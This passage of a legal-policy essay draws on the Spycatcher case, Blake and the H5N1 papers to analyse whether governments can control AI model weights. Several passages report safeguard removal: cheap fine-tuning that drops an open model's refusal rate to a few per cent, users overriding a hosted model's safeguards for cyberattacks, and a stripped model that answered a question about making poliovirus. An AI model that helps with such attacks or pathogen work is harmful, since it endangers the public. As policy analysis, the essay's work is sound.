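However, the court refused to bar the newspapers in advance from publishing information that any present or former officer might give them about the Spycatcher allegations. Keith explained that courts normally grant injunctions to prevent specific wrongs, and that a newspaper might have a good defence in a particular case. He said that if Wright published a second book in America or Australia and it became readily available in Britain, the newspapers would again be free to print its contents. This was very close to the result Lord Ackner had feared in 1987, when he warned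 of a "Charter for Traitors".

### Remedies against the author

The judges disagreed about whether Wright himself was still bound by his duty of confidence. Scott, the Court of Appeal and Griffiths held that he was, since he could not free himself from the duty by breaking it. Goff doubted this. He thought that someone who destroys a secret may owe money but can hardly have a duty to keep it, just as a nightwatchman who burns down the building he guards must pay for it but no longer has a building to guard. He left the question open because Wright was not a party to the case and nobody had argued the point.

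The government's counsel also expressly declined to claim copyright in the book. That claim might have worked, because a copyright owner can refuse to allow publication even when the contents are no longer secret. Scott saw a strong argument that the Crown was the rightful owner of the copyright, since the book was written in breach of duty to it, and Keith thought such a claim "might well succeed". The Crown could then have stopped an English edition and the *Sunday Times* serial, though other papers could still have reported the book and quoted from it.

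The House of Lords later extended the government's power to recover an author's profits in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000). George Blake, an officer of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had spied for the Soviet Union and escaped from a British prison to Moscow. His autobiography came out in Britain in 1990. Its contents were no longer confidential, so the government could not rely on a duty of confidence. But Blake had signed an undertaking in 1944 not to disclose official information, and the Law Lords held by four to one that the Crown could claim an account of profits for breach of that contract. They treated the order as exceptional. It was useful because Blake's English publisher still owed him about £90,000. Money that a foreign publisher had already paid to an author abroad would have been much harder to collect.

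Parliament had meanwhile passed the Official Secrets Act 1989. Section 1 makes it a crime for present or former members of the security and intelligence services to disclose, without authority, any information about security or intelligence they obtained through their position. The prosecution does not have to prove harm. To convict a journalist who publishes such information after an officer leaks it, the prosecution must show under section 5 that the disclosure was damaging and the journalist knew or had reason to believe it would be. The Act therefore treats officers more strictly than other people, much as the 1988 ruling did in civil law.

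### The Strasbourg judgments of 26 November 1991

The *Observer* and the *Guardian* had complained to Strasbourg in January 1988, while the ban was still in force. The *Sunday Times* brought its own case, and the European Court of Human Rights heard the two together. The main question was whether the ban had been "necessary in a democratic society", as Article 10 of the Convention requires. The court took this to mean that a restriction must meet a pressing social need and be proportionate, and that the state must give relevant and sufficient reasons for it.

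The court found, by 14 votes to 10, no violation before 30 July 1987. When Millett made his order, *Spycatcher* was still a manuscript and nobody knew exactly what it would contain. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a former senior officer would reveal something new and damaging. They also noted that the order left the two papers free to campaign for an inquiry and to quote the earlier disclosures. They admitted that a year was a long time to hold back news, but the events were old, and the newspapers had apparently not sought the speedy trial available to them.

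The court ruled unanimously that the ban violated Article 10 from 30 July 1987, when the Law Lords voted to keep it, until it ended in October 1988. The judges accepted that further publication might have prejudiced the Attorney General's claim at trial. They found this a relevant but insufficient reason for the ban, because even a permanent injunction would have covered material that was no longer confidential. They acknowledged "some difference between the casual importation of copies" and mass publication in the press, accepting that the ban could still keep Wright's story from many British readers, but they did not think this justified it.

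The European Court of Human Rights also rejected the national security argument. It agreed with Scott that the government's purpose had changed from keeping secrets to protecting MI5's efficiency and reputation. It questioned whether suing the newspapers achieved more than the steps already taken against Wright, and it shared Lord Oliver's doubt about restraining the press to punish Wright and deter others. It noted that the government could also seek an account of profits. The judges' main reason was that the ban stopped newspapers from reporting information that was already available on a matter of legitimate public concern. The *Observer* and the *Guardian* had not asked for damages, but the court ordered the government to pay them £100,000 towards their costs.

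The ten dissenters thought the ban had been wrong from the start. Five of them, led by Judge De Meyer, rejected all prior restraint of the press except in war or a comparable emergency. They would have left the state to prosecute or sue after publication. Judge Martens argued that Millett's test wrongly made the newspapers justify publishing. He thought the Attorney General should have had to show that he would probably win a permanent ban. He also thought Millett should have considered how likely it was that Wright could publish legally in the United States. This criticism relies partly on hindsight, since no American publisher announced an edition until May 1987, but the First Amendment's protections were already well known in 1986.

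Judge Pettiti argued that free expression in one country should not depend on whether someone has already published the same material in another. Under the majority's reasoning it partly did, because the British press gained the right to report Wright's allegations only after an American company published them. The majority could reply that until then the government still had a real chance of keeping something secret.

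### What the judges meant by futile

Only Bridge explicitly called the injunction futile, but the other judges who ruled against the ban agreed that it could no longer keep the book's contents secret. They did not find that the ban had no effect on readership. Scott described people who would not obtain a copy while it lasted, and Goff objected to artificially limiting the number of readers, which makes sense only if the ban was limiting it. The newspapers won because a smaller readership did not protect the secrets, and the government could not show that it protected anything else important enough to justify the ban.

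In Strasbourg, two dissenting judges, Martens and Pekkanen, claimed that states can no longer stop information from crossing frontiers. Neither the Strasbourg majority nor the House of Lords in 1988 ruled this. Lord Oliver had come closest in England in his 1987 dissent, where he wrote that an attempt to shut out public discussion from abroad was "certain to be ineffective". Scott quoted the passage with approval.

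The courts also had no evidence of what an import ban could have done, because the government never imposed one. Bridge treated the decision to allow imports as one of the two basic facts of the case, and the European Court of Human Rights mentioned it in explaining how the situation had changed by July 1987. If customs officers had kept most copies out, Keith and Goff could not have relied so heavily on how easily people in Britain could get the book. The newspapers would probably still have had the better case, since foreign intelligence services could have read the book anyway and foreign papers would still have brought its contents into the country. But the judges never had to decide whether a ban that kept the book scarce in Britain would have been lawful.

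## How far the case applies to AI model weights and dangerous research

Governments now face a similar problem with AI models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. If a developer in one country publishes its weights, another government may want to keep them from its own residents, much as Britain tried to stop English newspapers from printing material from a book on sale in American shops.

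Writers on AI policy do not seem to have used the Spycatcher case, so the comparison is an untested analogy. The House of Lords ruled on the English law of confidence, and its decision does not bind other countries or any legislature. A parliament could outlaw the use of a published model without claiming that it was still secret, just as it can outlaw a drug whose recipe is in chemistry textbooks. The case is useful mainly because the judges had to work out what a ban could still protect after publication abroad.

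How far the case applies to an AI model depends partly on how the developer releases it. Anyone can download and keep the weights of an open-weight model. People can use a hosted model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can withdraw it at any time.

### Three views of control

Muffett argues in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless* that attempts to keep weights secret will fail. His main example is Unix, an operating system whose source code AT&T licensed to universities under strict conditions. Academics needed the code for research, so they copied and shared it, and by about 1995 the free system Linux had made the secrecy worthless. He thinks attempts to control cryptography and the copying of music and films also failed. Muffett was writing about protecting weights from theft, but his argument is stronger for weights that a developer has deliberately published.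 The reporter Tony Peng has said that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers.

The Unix story shows that secrecy can be a poor way to keep a commercial lead. It is weaker evidence about how much harm a state could prevent by making a dangerous program harder to get, because Unix was not dangerous. By Muffett's own dates, the old restrictions also lasted about twenty years.

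Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, says American law could act on repositories such as Hugging Face, where most people find models, and on the cloud companies that rent out the computers to run them. He wants to ban only those open models that fail a safety assessment. He points out that governments outlaw guns and copyright infringement without expecting everyone to obey, and concludes that states need not give up on control. Muffett, by contrast, cites copied music as proof that control fails. Both are partly right, because the law never stopped illegal copying but did make it risky for established companies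 to take part. Whether that is enough depends on whom the government is worried about.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) conclude in *Beyond the Binary* that control has to come before release, because nobody can recall published weights and users can remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. They would let developers release a model more openly only as the developers produce credible evidence that it is safe. They acknowledge that the lack of a common standard is a difficulty. One company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, so the proposal works only if every capable developer follows it voluntarily or is required to by its government.

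### Two hosted models withdrawn in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American AI company, that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026), Fable 5 was essentially Mythos with added safeguards, and the department acted on reports that users could override the safeguards and use the model for cyberattacks. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

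According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, the government had in effect withdrawn a technology globally with a secret letter. No order against *Spycatcher* could have done this. The essay also raised the question of whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. A customer with employees in Canada soon sued, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026). By then the department had allowed a release to selected trusted partners. It lifted the controls after nearly three weeks, when Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards.

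Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, thinks the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while similar capabilities were available elsewhere. The Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the directive, and Lawfare reported that the Japanese developer Sakana was advertising a model free of "the risk of export controls". But the government had also obtained new safeguards, which may be why it lifted the order. Either way, the restriction could work only because Anthropic kept the weights on servers it controlled. If the company had published them, switching off its servers would not have affected the copies other people already had.

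### Kimi K3 and the American response

American officials had much less power over Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that announced in July 2026 that it would publish the weights of its model Kimi K3 on 27 July. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were an option, as was the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations on it. Moonshot published the weights anyway. The British government had been similarly unsuccessful when it wrote to Viking Penguin's English parent company.

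By September the administration was considering whether to put Moonshot on the Entity List and make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) noted that no Chinese developer had been put on the list over distillation by mid-October. In November Reuters reported that officials were weighing a milder measure, which would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they used Chinese models (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without angering industry or Beijing.

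Two days later, on 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on this use, having investigated Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already common across the American economy but hard to trace, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives some of the committees' figures. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from the leading repository over the previous year. An Airbnb assistant running on Alibaba's Qwen models handled about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and DoorDash said that replacing one deeply embedded model could take up to six months. The committees thought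 that companies chose these models because they were cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that Beijing was using them to make other countries dependent.

The report makes twelve recommendations. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the main ones, which include an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. These would control what certain organisations may run but leave the weights available to everyone else. The British government had no comparable middle course with *Spycatcher*, because it objected to anyone reading the book.

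### Harm that recurs with each use

Lord Keith refused the injunctions because publication abroad had already done all the damage the book could do. A dangerous model is different because each new user can use it to harm others. The House committees described attacks on several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The committees also reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyberattack programs on its own. According to Bot Mutiny, they estimated that $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusal rate from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

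Keith's main reason for lifting the ban therefore does not apply to a model like this. His example of the Duchess of Argyll is closer, because a second publication could do new harm by reaching new people. The Strasbourg judges saw some difference between casual imports and mass publication but did not think it justified the ban. But if a model helps people attack banks, mass publication could raise the number of people able to do so from dozens to many thousands.

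A ban would still have to keep the model away from the people likely to misuse it. Intelligence services and skilled criminals could get a copy even if American law banned it, just as any embassy could buy *Spycatcher*. A ban would work better against amateurs, who may give up if the file is not on a well-known website. It would also take the model away from people who use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. Many Chinese models do only harmless work, such as answering Airbnb's guests. To ban those, a government would need a different reason, such as the fear of dependence on China, to which the Spycatcher judgments have little relevance.

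### Computing power and hosting

Anyone with a copy of *Spycatcher* could read it, but running a large AI model takes powerful computers, which most people and many companies rent. This gives a state a means of control over models that it never had over books. If American law made cloud companies liable for hosting a particular model, most large businesses would probably stop using it within months.

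Control over computing power has limits. Muffett mentions hobbyists running models with 671 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) on computers costing $1,500. Such a machine would be far too slow for Airbnb, but it might be enough for one patient attacker. A cloud company may also fail to recognise a banned model that someone has altered and renamed. MacCarthy accepts that American law cannot easily reach data centres and customers abroad. Such control is therefore more likely to reduce use of a model than to end it. Nobody knows by how much, because the United States has not tried it, just as Britain never tried an import ban.

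### What a few months are worth

The delay that Mr Justice Millett ordered in 1986 mattered to the government only because it kept the book's contents secret until a trial.

With AI, a delay can be useful in itself. In September 2026, according to the House committees, an American developer judged Zhipu's new model comparable at building cyberattack programs to Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Withholding Mythos Preview had therefore kept that ability out of free circulation for about five months. Software companies could use such a period to find and fix the flaws that such a model would exploit, if they had access to an equally capable one. If they did nothing, the delay would only postpone the attacks. An August 2026 article in Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may buy time but can no longer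 decide which country leads in AI.

Those five months came from withholding a model, which supports Özcan and colleagues. A ban imposed after publication delays only the people who obey it or cannot get around it. It could still be worthwhile for a very dangerous model, but the government would have to assume that the most capable attackers already had a copy.

### Whom a ban could bind

The 1988 ruling left insiders with a lifelong duty of confidence but let the newspapers publish. The same distinction makes sense for stolen weights. An employee who leaks them has broken a duty to the developer, and would owe damages or face prosecution no matter how many people had copied the file. Moonshot, by contrast, published its own model and owed the United States no duty of confidence.

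The alleged distillation is the nearest American equivalent to Wright's breach. The House committees say that federal investigations found Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models. This could justify a claim against the developers for the money they made, much like an account of profits, but collecting it in China would be harder than taking George Blake's royalties from an English publisher. The allegation is a weak reason to restrain Airbnb, which had no part in any distillation. Bot Mutiny notes that neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so they resemble the *Observer* and the *Guardian* more than the *Sunday Times*, which had bought its serial rights. Such companies may have to pay in future, because some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

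Instead of relying on confidence, a legislature could base duties on what each party could still have prevented, which is the test that dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* suggests. A developer controls training and release, and a repository controls security checks and access to the files. A company that builds the model into a product controls what data it can reach and which actions need human approval. These duties would continue after publication because they do not depend on secrecy. They would do little about a private individual who runs a model at home.

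American export rules on AI have distinguished between published and unpublished model weights. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued an interim final rule that required a licence to export the weights of the largest closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework* notes that the rule did not cover open-weight models. In May 2025 the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

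### Cooperation from China

The Australian High Court refused to enforce Britain's governmental interests even though the two countries were close allies. The United States can expect even less help from China, whose State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". Zhipu was already on the Entity List when it released the model that worried the House committees.

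China may nevertheless restrict its models for reasons of its own. The committees mention reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Fedasiuk (*The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, 2026) expects that the most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable.

MacCarthy thinks the American and Chinese governments could cooperate on narrow technical dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as they already do against online scams. He would make access to the American market conditional on safety tests for every model, open or closed. Washington's voluntary review apparently exempts open-weight models, which he thinks gives up a good bargaining position. An international agreement on AI is harder to imagine than the one among allied nations that Lord Keith suggested in 1988, because China's agreement matters most.

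### The bird flu papers of 2011–12

Dangerous research resembles both the memoir and the model, because a scientific paper is information that a reader with the right laboratory can use to make something harmful. The best-known attempt to hold back such research concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that often kills the people it infects but rarely spreads between them. In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison created versions that spread through the air between ferrets. Scientists use ferrets as a rough substitute for humans in flu research.

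In December 2011 the American government asked both teams, and the journals *Science* and *Nature*, to publish their general conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The request was not binding and followed the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. The journals waited while officials looked, without success, for a workable way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them. A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a further delay. At the end of March, after seeing revised versions, the advisory board also supported publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

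The Dutch government told Fouchier that, under European rules on technology with both civilian and military uses, he needed an export licence before he could send his paper to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. Erasmus then challenged the requirement, because the rules exempt basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. A Dutch district court interpreted both exemptions narrowly and ruled against Erasmus in September 2013. In July 2015 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal set that judgment aside, but only because Erasmus had no legal interest in contesting a licence it had asked for and obtained. The court therefore did not settle whether scientists need permission to publish such work.

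Both governments acted while the papers were still manuscripts. Every English appeal judge thought Millett had been right to restrain the newspapers at the same stage, before publication. The delay of about six months gave the board time to examine the revised papers and change its mind. But a Dutch refusal would have stopped only Fouchier, because Kawaoka had reached a similar result by a different method in Wisconsin, where Dutch export law did not apply.

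Someone who wanted to misuse either paper would still have needed a suitable laboratory, the starting virus and considerable skill. Governments can restrict access to the laboratory and the virus even after publication, but AI may reduce the skill required. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and the model answered. Producing a working virus would take much more than an answer, but anyone with the weights and a computer able to run them could get one from the model.
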